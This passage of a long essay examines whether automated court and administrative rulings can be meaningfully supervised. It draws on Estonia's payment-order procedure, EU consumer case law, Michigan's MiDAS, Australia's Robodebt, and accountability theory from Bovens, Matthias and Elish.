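
The person who first sees the fault may have no power to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues give the example of AI that assesses job applicants. The recruiter handling an applicant can replace the software's assessment with their own, but only the overseers of the whole system and those responsible for compliance can switch it off. A court officer who spots an unread receipt likewise needs a quick way to reach someone who can switch the system off. Switching it off does not itself detect errors,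 and it delays 19,800 correct rulings a month to prevent 200 wrong ones. Sometimes one class of claims can be halted while the rest continue, as happened in Estonia.

Halting the system also leaves past rulings unchanged. When the calculator in the English divorce form was found to be faulty, the Ministry of Justice put a corrected version online within four days, but dealing with the old cases took longer. When Vara reported the results of the search to Parliament, six weeks after the first alert, only 1,403 of the affected cases were still live. In the closed cases, the parties had to apply using HMCTS's *Notice of Application to vary or set aside a financial order*, a form for people who asserted that the error had "materially or significantly affected" their order. They therefore had to work out whether a wrong total had influenced an outcome that might be years old. According to Family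 Law's *Errors in old Form E1 version*, a related form was later found to have errors too, after people had believed the problem was over.

When a later fault occurred, the same court service stopped its search early. Case-management software sometimes hid documents from people using a case file, apparently mostly in the tribunal that hears appeals about social security benefits. The BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing* draws on a leaked internal report, according to which senior technical staff had given warnings since 2019. The service eventually looked at three months of cases and identified 609 with possible problems. Staff examined 109 of these, found one with a potentially significant effect, and decided that no further checks were needed. If the 109 were typical, five or six of the 609 had a potentially significant problem, and the fault is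 thought to have lasted several years, not just the three months checked. Managers also decided not to inform judges and lawyers, reasoning that this was likely to do more harm than good. The service maintained that it had found no evidence that the fault had affected the outcome of any case.

It has since widened the search. *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (Sackman, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, reported that new digital tools were analysing about 700,000 cases. In a first sample of 455 potentially affected cases, one lacked a document that the judge confirmed could have changed the outcome. The parties in that case could ask for a new hearing. The rate is low, but the sample does not show whether any particular case outside it was affected.

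Courts make their rulings final so that the winner can rely on them. The plumber may already have spent the 300 euros. If a closed case can be reopened only when a party applies, the customer has to receive a letter, understand it and act, and she may be a defendant who did not respond the first time. A statute could instead let the court correct every affected ruling itself. Caputo warns that setting aside all of an agency's decisions could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many the fault did not affect. He prefers to send the matter back to the agency while the decisions stand, unless the system has consistently denied people what they were due.

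If a court uses fixed-rule software and has kept the original data, it can rerun the 20,000 cases on the repaired version and reopen only the 200 in which the result changes. A language model's results can change on a rerun even without a repair, so people would have to read the files with changed results before deciding which cases to reopen.

### Is software easier to supervise than judges?

Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, thinks oversight of the whole system could be meaningful. If one of several thousand human adjudicators has an unusual bias, a successful appeal corrects one decision and may not change how that person decides the next case. An order to improve an algorithm affects every case the algorithm handles. He therefore argues that moving adjudication into one or a few systems would allow more rigorous evaluation and correction than a human workforce does. His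 argument concerns mass administrative decisions with fairly definite criteria, such as benefit claims.

A supervisor can give software the same file twice with only the defendant's name changed, whereas a judge would remember the first one. The supervisor can also run a new version on a thousand old cases overnight. The cost of auditing need not rise with the caseload, since a sample of 300 files gives nearly the same precision for two million rulings as for 20,000. Caputo accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of audits grows in step with the complexity of the systems. Audits are likely to be weakest for small groups, because a court that wanted a sample of 300 from each of twenty groups would have to read 6,000 files.

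But the veterans' board already had a central review office, random samples and years of records, and it did not use them to reduce its errors because it wanted to report a high accuracy rate. A court that has bought expensive software will want to do the same. Caputo concedes that internal auditors are not enough and adds outside government auditors, with central review of the most consequential systems. He would have judges presume that an agency's use of AI is technically reasonable if it has completed the required audits, unless a challenger proves a specific flaw. The veterans' board, despite its errors, could have pointed to an impressive audit programme. Caputo's scheme also relies on courts to check agencies, so a court that rules by software would be checking itself unless another body did so.

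A bad correction also spreads. An update that enables the software to read cash receipts might make it misread bank transfers for everybody at once. Caputo suggests that any update that materially changes the results, the reasoning or the people affected should require public notice and new documentation. With language models, a correction may not fix every similar case. His claim is therefore most convincing for fixed-rule software with clear right answers. For disputed facts, it remains possible, but no court has demonstrated it.

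### Tracking and tracing

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that putting a person on the loop does not guarantee control if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond what people can follow. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for control that do not require anyone to approve each action. They developed these conditions for autonomous weapons but intended them to apply more widely.

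The first condition is tracking, which means that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and would behave differently if these were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake until it turned out to be relying on snow in the background. In the plumber's case, the software should order 600 euros because the customer paid 300, and would have to order 900 if she had paid nothing. Software that orders 900 either way does not track payments, even though it is right about every defendant who has paid nothing. A tester can find this error at once by running the same file with and without the receipt, while an auditor who samples ordinary files may never notice it.

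The reasons can be those of legislators or designers as well as the supervisor's, so software can in principle satisfy this condition without a judge's involvement. Baum and colleagues, who build on this work, distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. Suppose an order for payment goes to the debtor's old address. Two weeks pass without an objection, and the enforcement order follows. The software has applied each rule correctly but defeated the purpose of the deadline, which was to give the debtor a chance to answer. A supervisor who checks only whether the software obeys its rules will not detect this problem.

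The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or running the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the necessary knowledge, but no one person meets the condition. The same could easily happen in a court. Its technicians may know that the software skips handwritten attachments and assume that a judge deals with them, while the court's president answers for the system but has seen only its 99% accuracy rate.

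Training and a clear assignment of duties could fix this. The president would have to learn what the software cannot read, and accept that a defendant may blame the court for it. But tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons only often enough, not every time. A system that is right in 99% of cases, under a well-informed supervisor who takes responsibility for it, could meet both conditions even in the month when it wrongly orders the customer to pay 900 euros.

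## Does the right to object or appeal bring a human back in?

Defenders of automated rulings often argue that nobody has to review each one as long as anyone harmed by a ruling can demand a judge. In their view, debtors who dispute a claim will object and get an ordinary trial, while the rest will pay or stay silent because they accept it. Judges then spend their time only on disputed cases.

One strength of the defence is that the person who objects often knows more than any reviewer could. The plumber's customer knows about the 300 euros in cash, which no German court officer would find on file. She only has to read the letter, see that the figure is too high and object in time.

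Human review then depends on whether people in her position object. For years, Estonia relied on people to object, and its courts eventually stopped using the procedure for the largest group of claims.

### Estonia's order for payment

Creditors in Estonia can use the order for payment for claims of up to 8,000 euros, including interest and other additions, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*. All applications go electronically to one department of Pärnu County Court. The creditor briefly describes the basis of the debt and the evidence it could produce at a trial, but doesn't have to attach the evidence.

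The court then sends the debtor a proposal for payment. She has 15 days to object, or 30 if she receives it abroad, and she doesn't have to give a reason. She can also object to only part of the claim. For example, the plumber's customer could admit that she owes 600 euros and dispute the other 300, and the court would order her to pay the 600 and hear the rest as an ordinary lawsuit.

If she does nothing, the court orders her to pay the full 900 euros. She then has another 15 days to appeal, but only on a few permitted grounds. She can argue that the proposal reached her too late through no fault of her own, that something beyond her control prevented her from objecting, or that the case did not meet the conditions for the procedure. She can also argue that the claim is clearly unfounded, but the portal defines this as a claim that the law would not support even on the facts in the creditor's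 own application, and on those facts the plumber's claim is sound. Her receipt may therefore not help her on appeal, although she could have objected on day 15 without mentioning it.

The Estonian parliament deliberately left out any check of the evidence. In a 2011 analysis for Estonia's Supreme Court, Vutt notes that the court grants an application without checking whether the creditor has proved the claim. The original bill would have required the court to refuse an unpersuasive application, meaning one that would fail even if everything in it were true, but parliament did not pass that clause in the same form.

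Under sections 489.2 and 489.3 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge, an assistant judge (a court official who handles routine matters) or the court's information system can issue the order. An order that an assistant judge signs is not fully autonomous. The figures for the procedure don't separate these orders from any that the system issued by itself, so they can't show how well machine rulings work. They do show how much a right to object achieves when nobody at the court checks whether the debt exists. The lack of a check leaves the debtor in the same position whether an official or a computer program issues the order.

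### Counting the people who stay silent

The Estonian justice ministry counted 47,380 applications in 2024, of which 52% concerned consumer credit. The court issued about 20,000 orders on consumer credit that year. Sixteen bulk filers could submit up to 100 claims at once. Four assistant judges and about 30 clerks at the court checked the form of the applications but not their substance. If the assistant judges had shared the applications equally, each would have had nearly 12,000.

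Only 7% of cases went on to ordinary proceedings, either because the debtor objected or because the court could not deliver the proposal. The objection rate could be lower than 7%, because that figure includes debtors the court never reached. It could also be higher, because a creditor can ask in advance for the case to end if the debtor objects, and the figure may leave out those cases.

Courts later found that creditors had submitted false data on a large scale, so many debtors must have stayed silent about claims they had grounds to contest. The small number of cases that went further is therefore not good evidence that nearly all the debtors owed the money.

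Suppose 20,000 debtors receive a proposal for payment, and the creditor has inflated the sum in 2,000 of them. If 21% of the overcharged debtors object, 420 leave the procedure and the other 1,580 receive an order to pay too much. To reduce that number to 100, 95% of the overcharged debtors would have to object.

The overall objection rate limits how well the safeguard can have worked. If 7% of 20,000 debtors object, there are 1,400 objections. Even if every objection came from an overcharged debtor, and none were made out of confusion or to gain time, 600 of the 2,000 inflated orders would still stand. A high objection rate doesn't show that the safeguard worked, because most of the objections could come from people who owe the money.

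Creditors can make the same calculation. If a lender adds 300 euros to each of those 2,000 claims, the 1,580 debtors who stay silent owe it an extra 474,000 euros in total. If the lender has asked for contested cases to end, the 420 objections cost it little, because it can drop those claims without showing a judge the loan contract. Each objection protects the person who made it, but the court may learn nothing about the lender.

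A random audit could have found inflated claims only if the auditors had asked the lenders for their contracts, which were not in the court's file. The court could also have counted objections by creditor. A lender whose debtors object three times as often as other lenders' debtors deserves a closer look, even if no single case draws attention.

### How long the fault lasted

Judges and legal scholars had warned about the procedure long before the courts stopped using it for consumer credit. In 2012, after an EU judgment on Spain's payment orders, Estonian legal writers, including Villu Kõve, now the chief justice, asked whether Estonia's own procedure would have to end or change considerably. *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs* (Kalamees, Sein and Saare, 2025), a study by legal scholars at the University of Tartu, reports that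 no major change followed.

In March 2014, the Supreme Court drew the legislature's attention to quick loans. It warned that people who take them out typically know little about the law, so many of those entitled to protection under the rule against grossly one-sided deals might not receive it (quoted in Tarvis and Volens, 2025, *Krediidivõimelisuse hindamise kohustuse täitmise kontroll maksekäsu kiirmenetluses*). The court thought an explicit cap on interest, together with official supervision of the lenders, would work better than leaving borrowers to rely on that rule.

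Amendments that took effect in 2018 excluded claims against consumers from the procedure if the late-payment interest was excessive or the loan cost more than the legal maximum. A clerk or a program can check both by comparing numbers. Neither check shows whether the lender should have made the loan. Lenders must assess whether a borrower can afford to repay, and a court needs the lender's records to know whether they did.

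In November 2023, according to Kalamees and colleagues, the Supreme Court held that lenders must prove they lent responsibly even in payment-order cases, and that the court must check this on its own initiative. The ruling exposed a contradiction, which Kõve described to two committees of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, on 4 May 2026. According to the minutes (Riigikogu, 2026), he explained that issuing these orders is an act of judging, but that the court officials who run the procedure are not allowed to judge the substance of a case. The officials therefore had neither the documents nor the authority to carry out the check the law required.

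In 2025 the courts stopped processing most of these claims. Kai Härmand, head of the civil division of Harju District Court, said that lenders were giving loans to people who should not receive them, and that by issuing the orders "we're just creating more debtors" (ERR News, *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*). The justice ministry also moved to suspend bulk access for filers who had abused it.

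The halt came about 13 years after the first warnings. Objections may have helped indirectly, because a contested claim goes to an ordinary court, where a judge sees the contract and can notice how a lender works. Thousands of debtors had first-hand knowledge of their own loans, but their objections did not themselves stop the procedure. Judges stopped it after comparing the procedure as a whole with what the law required.

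The halt also caused harm. Kõve told the committees that thousands of claims went unprocessed in 2025, and some of them must have been valid. Creditors could not easily go to a judge instead. In its *Selgitustaotlus* (2026), a letter to the justice minister, TF Bank complained that since 1 January 2026 every county court had been assigning only a very limited number of consumer-credit cases to judges, and it reminded the minister of the constitutional right to go to court. A right to demand a judge helps less when judges are already overwhelmed, and a debtor who objects to a false claim may wait a long time for a ruling.

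### When a court must look without being asked

In several cases about unfair terms in consumer contracts, the EU's Court of Justice has considered whether a right to object is enough. Under a 1993 directive, such terms do not bind the consumer. The Court's answer depends on own-motion review, in which a court checks a legal point that no party has raised.

As Kalamees and colleagues explain, the Court regards consumers as the weaker party because they may not know their rights and so may not invoke them. Only intervention by someone outside the contract can correct the imbalance. The Court at first allowed national courts to check for unfair terms on their own initiative, and later required them to. The Court also expects this duty to deter businesses. A lender has less reason to include an unfair term if courts will refuse to apply it even when the borrower does not object.

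*Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) concerned a Spanish borrower's 30,000-euro car loan, which charged 29% interest on late payments. Spanish law did not let the court that received the bank's application examine this rate unless the borrower objected. The Court of Justice held that a national court must be able to examine such a rate without an objection if it has the legal and factual information it needs. It saw a significant risk that consumers would not object, because the deadline was short, a defence could cost too much compared with the debt, they did not know their rights, or the application gave too little information.

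The Spanish judge had lowered the rate to 19%, and the Court rejected this as well. If judges only reduce an unfair term to a reasonable level, a lender loses nothing by trying it and still collects the higher rate from everyone who doesn't come before an attentive judge.

The Polish case *Profi Credit Polska* (2018) concerned a lender that relied on a promissory note, a signed promise to pay, without filing the loan contract. The court could check only whether the note was valid. To get a fuller review, a borrower had to object within two weeks, present facts and evidence with the objection, and pay three times the lender's court fees. The Court of Justice held that a state may not issue payment orders against consumers in this way if the court cannot check for unfair terms and the rules on objecting do not protect the borrower effectively. In *PKO Bank Polski*, decided the same year, the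 creditor relied on an extract from its own books. The Court linked the question to the fundamental right to an effective remedy, which a procedure can violate if it creates a significant risk that consumers will not object.

On this reasoning, a right to object can be a real safeguard, but a state has to consider whether people are likely to use it, not just whether the law grants it. Kalamees and colleagues add that the Court judges a procedural rule in the context of the whole procedure, including how it runs in practice. Estonia's rules are easier on debtors than Poland's were, because an objection needs neither reasons nor evidence. But an Estonian debtor has 15 days to object and after that only a narrow appeal, whereas a German debtor gets a second chance to object before the creditor can enforce.

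Heavy workload is the most common reason for automating these procedures. In *DSK Bank* (2020), a Bulgarian case, the Court held that a national court may not skip the check because of practical difficulties such as workload. A state therefore can't defend unreviewed orders against consumers simply by saying that its judges have no time to read the contracts.

The check can also come later. In *Finanmadrid* (2016), a Spanish court official without the power to assess contract terms had issued the order, and the Court of Justice held that the judge who enforces such an order must be able to assess them. According to Kalamees and colleagues, the same applies in bankruptcy proceedings if no court has already checked the terms. This helps debtors who missed the deadline, but it also makes a creditor's unreviewed order less final than it looks.

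A court that checks for unfair terms and finds none must give at least brief reasons and warn the consumer that she will lose the chance to raise the point later unless she objects in time. An order that contains only a sum and a deadline does neither, whether a person or a computer produced it.

Software could do some of this review. A program can check interest rates against a limit, as the German one does, but it would need the contract to assess other terms. If creditors had to file their contracts, a language model could probably pick out many suspicious terms. However, the Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether this would count as a check by the court itself.

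The case law protects only consumers, so a small company that receives an order to pay under an unfair contract cannot rely on it. It also covers only the terms of the contract, not what happened afterwards. A judge who read all of the plumber's terms would find nothing wrong with them and would still not know about the 300 euros, because the file does not mention that sum.

The scope of the duty is also disputed. The Court of Justice has held that national courts must be able to check on their own initiative whether a lender assessed the borrower's ability to repay, but it has not yet ruled on whether this applies to payment-order cases. Jüri Puust, a Swedbank lawyer who represented the banking association before the parliamentary committees, argued that Estonia was acting before the EU's judges had settled the question and that no other member state had introduced a similar prohibition.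 This is a fair objection to the claim that EU law required Estonia to act, but it does not show that borrowers were protected, since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling had already made the check compulsory in Estonia.

### Michigan's fraud findings

An appeal protects people even less when they don't know there is anything to appeal. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had committed benefit fraud. These were administrative decisions, not court rulings, but they had similar effects, and people had 30 days to contest them.

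The system looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with ten days to reply, and it could treat a missing answer as a sign of fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit against the people and companies involved, claimants alleged that the questionnaires went to online accounts that many people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. Anyone the system found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some of the plaintiffs said they learned of the accusation only when the agency began taking their money, after the time for an appeal had passed.

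The agency later re-examined 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% of them had been wrong. The accused had the right to appeal throughout. If that right had worked as a safeguard for the system, many successful appeals should have made it clear within months that nearly all the accusations were false. Instead, the agency kept the automated process running for almost two years.

Redress took far longer. The state refunded about 21 million dollars. In 2022, after Michigan's highest court had allowed the claimants to sue for damages, the state agreed to pay another 20 million to settle their class action. By then, someone who had lost a tax refund in 2014 had waited eight years.

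Michigan's error rate is too extreme to serve as an estimate for courts, but its process shows two dangers that the Estonian procedure partly avoids. In Michigan, silence could count against people who had never seen the question, and the state could collect the money before they found out. In Estonia, the court must deliver the proposal to the debtor. If it does so in any way other than electronically or in person against a signature, and she misses the deadline through no fault of her own, she can appeal on that ground. She can also object before there is an order, so the creditor has nothing to enforce in the meantime.

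### The agentic referee

An objection is much more likely to bring a human back in when both sides have lawyers who will read the ruling closely. *The agentic referee* (Schwartz, 2026) sets out a procedure that relies on this. Schwartz, a California judge, would let AI propose decisions in disputes over discovery, the stage at which American litigants demand documents and answers from each other. In the civil department where she sat until recently, the first free date for a motion was more than four months away.

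Both sides would have to agree to use the system. It would receive the same papers as a judge and rely only on those and on verifiable legal sources. It would consider each request and the objections to it, then propose a decision with reasons. Both sides would see the proposed decision, and a judge would decide afresh any part that either side objected to. A discovery motion can contain hundreds of individual disputes, but the judge might have to decide only a handful, already examined by parties with a strong incentive to find mistakes.

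Schwartz would limit the proposal to cases where both sides have lawyers and roughly comparable capacity. Judges would keep the most severe decisions, such as penalties that end a case, and the software would need vetting before anyone used it.

She presents the model as one of meaningful human oversight, with a judge ultimately responsible for every decision. But she concedes that much of the benefit would disappear if the judge had to verify the whole proposal first. California's court rules require judges and staff to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material they use. Schwartz suggests that vetting the software, showing its output to both sides and having a judge decide any objections might together satisfy that duty. If so, a judge would not have to examine the parts that nobody challenged. If no one had to approve those parts either, they would take effect without individual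 review, although they would settle procedural disputes, not the claim itself.

Silence is better evidence of agreement here than in Estonia. Both parties know about the procedure because they chose it, and they have seen the reasoning. A lawyer who lets a proposed decision stand has probably read it and decided it was right or not worth contesting.

Some errors would still get through. The two lawyers can miss the same point, and neither has much reason to object to a mistake that harms someone outside the lawsuit, such as a patient whose medical records one company must hand to another. Research on anchoring also suggests that a judge who has seen the AI's proposal may find it hard to ignore when deciding an objection. Schwartz's proposal has not yet been piloted, so there is no evidence of how often parties would object or how often judges would agree with them.

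The claims that courts most want to automate are almost the opposite of these. In debt cases, one side files thousands of claims and has lawyers and software to prepare them, while the other side receives a letter. Schwartz's conditions would exclude nearly all debt cases.

### Making silence less costly

Courts can make it easier to object. In their committee evidence, Estonia's banks cited a University of Tartu opinion, commissioned by the justice ministry, that recommended a longer deadline and a simpler form. Both would help someone like the plumber's customer. A letter that listed the original price, any payments received and each added charge, rather than only a total, would help her further, because she could see at once that her 300 euros were missing.

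The cost of objecting is harder to remove. A debtor in Estonia can object without giving reasons, but the objection can lead to a lawsuit, and if she loses, she pays considerably more than she would have under the payment order. Martin Länts, who spoke for a group of lenders, used this as an argument for keeping claims in the faster procedure. The same risk might lead a debtor who believes she owes 600 euros to pay the 900 euros claimed. Her right to dispute only the other 300 euros reduces that risk but does not remove it.

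Estonia's bill 854 would reduce what a creditor gains when a debtor does not respond. Under the version that the committees discussed in May 2026, lenders could use the payment order to recover only the sum lent and interest at the statutory rates. To recover the higher interest set in the contract, or fees and collection costs, they would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit and prove that they had lent responsibly.

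The difference can be large. Estonian law caps the total annual cost of consumer credit, and at the time of the hearing the cap was 46.86%. On 1,000 euros over a year, a lender could claim up to about 469 euros in interest and charges. Puust put statutory interest at 2.15%, or 21.50 euros. Kõve put the higher statutory rate for late payment at 11.5%, or 115 euros.

Under Estonian law, a lender that breaks the rules on responsible lending has to recalculate the debt at a lower rate. An official or program that issues an order without the lender's records cannot tell whether the lender broke those rules, so the bill's limit in effect treats every lender as if it had. A borrower who does not respond then owes roughly what she would owe if a judge had examined the loan and found a breach. A lender that followed the rules has to go to a judge itself, and it is much better equipped to do so than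 the borrower.

Lenders objected to this. Katri Tomson of FinanceEstonia, an industry association, told the committees that the bill presumed a breach that had often not occurred. She also expected creditors to recover the loan through the fast procedure and sue separately for the interest, which would increase the courts' workload rather than reduce it. The judges' association also feared a heavier workload. Länts noted that banks had charged an average of 12.27% on new consumer loans in March, so even ordinary bank loans would be affected. Kõve called the bill a compromise, since the alternative was to exclude consumer credit from the procedure completely.

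The parliament passed the bill on 17 June 2026 by 56 votes to 8, as Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026) records.

The restriction on interest covers only consumer credit. *Arvamus TsMS ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, an opinion submitted on the planned changes, said that phone contracts and residential leases also contain unfair terms, and that courts should be able to check them in payment-order cases. A cap on interest also would not stop a creditor from giving a false figure for the original debt. The plumber's 900 euros include no interest, so his customer would still have 15 days to object.

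## Who answers for a ruling that no person made?

Suppose software orders the plumber's customer to pay 900 euros despite her receipt, and she misses the deadline to object. She may still want someone to explain why the receipt did not count, and to face consequences if the explanation is bad. No judge decided her case, so it is not obvious whom she should ask.

### An actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify what they did to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

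Consequences can be informal, such as a minister having to resign or an official having to explain a failure on television. An ombudsman who can only publish a report still counts as a forum, because parliament can act on the report. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only passing on information. Transparency is not enough either, because no one in particular has to examine what the actor publishes. A court that publishes its software's error rate is transparent, but it becomes accountable when someone can question it about that rate and act if the answer is poor.

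Accountability also differs from control because it comes after the event. An officer who can stop any order has a good deal of control, but is not accountable if nobody asks how they used it.

Human judges don't set a very high standard of accountability. A judge who overlooks the receipt explains the decision once, in the written reasons. An appeal court can criticise those reasons and overturn the ruling, but it doesn't summon the judge to defend them, and the judge rarely suffers for an honest mistake.

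### Who could answer for the 900 euros?

The judge who presides over the court can describe how the software handles receipts and take the blame for keeping it in use. But that judge never saw the customer's case, so they have no reasons of their own to give for the result. If they read the file to find reasons, they are deciding the case for the first time.

The court's administrators are better able to establish the facts. If the software keeps records, they can find out which version ran and whether it registered the photograph. They can't defend the legal result, because deciding cases is not their job. Estonia's courts had the same problem with officials who issued orders but had no authority to judge the substance. Administrators can still answer to an auditor for a scanner that failed on photographs for three months.

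A justice minister answers to parliament for buying the system, but should refuse to discuss the customer's case, because explaining or correcting a single ruling would interfere with the court. The supplier may know better than anyone why the program missed the receipt, but its contract is with the court, not the customer. It could lose that contract if its product fails often enough, but is unlikely to lose it over one 300-euro claim. Members of the legislature that authorised the system answer to voters, but few voters choose a party for its policy on small claims.

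So the customer may have a forum for her own ruling, the appeal court, but no actor to bring before it. The system as a whole has many actors, which leads to what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a policy that many people worked on, and some of those people will have left.

A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, pick out any member, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens considers judging individuals the most morally adequate option, but it requires an investigation. Treating the court service as one actor is quicker and suits compensation, because the state could repay the customer without first finding out who was at fault. But it is worse at deterring an official from hiding a bad test result, since the official doesn't pay.

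### The responsibility gap

With some machines, an investigation might find that nobody was at fault. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator along with a manual that describes what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does not behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible.

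Machines that learn while they work do not fit this division. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting loses a company money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

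The German order-for-payment software doesn't raise this problem. Matthias sets apart systems whose rules people can read and correct, and if such a program ignores cash payments, somebody left them out of the rules. A language model fits the problem better, because no one can inspect it and tell how it will treat a receipt. But a court can insist on a version that does not change after testing, which gives it more control than the lift's manufacturer had.

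The usual reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly what will go wrong. A court that knowingly runs software with a 1% error rate on 20,000 claims a month expects about 200 wrong rulings, even if it can't tell who will get them. A forum can ask the people who chose the software, built it and kept it running why they thought 200 was acceptable. Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point".

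He is right that it is different, and the customer would notice. The reply provides people to answer for 200 wrong rulings a month, but nobody who can tell her why hers was wrong. It also covers only risks that people knew about or should have discovered. If a fault escapes every reasonable test, it would be unfair to punish anyone, but the state can still compensate her, much as insurance spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

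### The moral crumple zone

An expert who verified every output would close the responsibility gap. Matthias rejects this solution because people build such machines for places where no expert is available. A court with a backlog is in a similar position, and it may be tempted to appoint an overseer in name only.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She calls a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone". The person shields the technology and its owners from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who remain legally responsible for an aircraft that software controls for most of the flight.

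A court officer who monitors 2,000 orders in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. If the customer's case is discovered, the records will show that the officer was on duty and let the order through. The court can then demand an explanation and discipline the officer. That would satisfy every part of Bovens's definition, even though the officer could not have found the receipt in 14 seconds and the software will miss the next one.

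Accountability can meet every formal requirement and still fall on the wrong person. Whoever judges the overseer should first find out what the overseer could realistically have noticed and prevented, and who set the workload. The person who decided that one officer could oversee 2,000 orders a day had far more control over the result than the officer did.

### A judge accused of letting AI decide

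A judge who signs an AI's ruling is at least a named person, but in the United States the losing party probably can't sue that judge for damages. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided on 12 August 2026, a litigant sued the state-court judge in his case, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling, "without any discretionary human thought". The law professor Eugene Volokh published the main part of the federal court's decision in Reason.

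American judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for their rulings, even mistaken or malicious ones. The exceptions are nonjudicial acts and acts taken in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. The plaintiff relied on both exceptions, arguing that a judge who delegates the whole decision has not performed a judicial act and has no jurisdiction to issue the result.

Judge Gloria Navarro of the federal district court in Nevada rejected this. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by considering whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from a confrontation with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function, the dispute was about the plaintiff's pending case, and he had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers.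 He had also cited no authority on jurisdiction. Navarro dismissed the lawsuit.

None of those factors concerns whether the judge thought about the case. Immunity also ended the lawsuit before anyone examined the evidence, so nobody established whether the judge had used AI. Navarro did not decide whether a judge may lawfully rule that way, or whether the ruling should stand. Her trial-level decision does not bind other courts. It is compatible with *ARIHQ*, in which a Quebec court annulled an award because the arbitrator had delegated the reasoning. A party may be able to have a delegated ruling set aside without being able to recover damages from the person who delegated it.

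Immunity lets judges rule against rich or vindictive parties without fear of a lawsuit. Volokh points out that litigants can still challenge a judge's use of AI on appeal, by seeking an order from a higher court, or in disciplinary proceedings. A disciplinary complaint, in particular, has to be made against a judge.

If no judge made the ruling, a party can still appeal it where the law allows, but a disciplinary body has nobody to investigate for it. The case for judicial immunity is also weaker, because fear of a lawsuit can't influence software. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the US Supreme Court denied absolute immunity to a judge who had dismissed a probation officer, because the dismissal was an administrative act. Choosing software looks more like hiring staff than deciding a case, so court officials might have less protection for that choice than a judge has for a ruling. However,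 a supplier could argue that its program performs a judicial function and deserves the same immunity as a judge. No court appears to have settled either question.

### What happened after Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of whether institutions answer for automated decisions that are hard to attribute to one person, though it produced welfare debts rather than court rulings. From 2015 the government used it to recover supposed overpayments, relying heavily on what APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) calls "income averaging". Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, averaging spread the money over all 26 fortnights. The person therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment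 and to owe benefits back.

Robodebt's automation followed business rules and was "extremely rigid", according to the official report quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Anyone with access to those rules could have compared them with the statute, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against averaging. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in such decisions. Another 114 tribunal decisions accepted averaging without considering the law that might have made it unlawful. The tribunal had real power over each debt that came before it, but the scheme continued.

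In November 2019, nearly three years after heavy public criticism began, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court described a "massive failure of public administration". Its orders gave legal effect to the government's promises to withdraw about A$1.763 billion in debts and refund about A$751 million taken from 381,000 people. The government also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle the class action.

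A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also found that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations. Lawyers for the recipients then challenged the 2021 settlement, which had not taken this into account. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. That averages A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 claimants reported in SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. People who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had taken their own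 lives after receiving debt notices, and criticised officials who were "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

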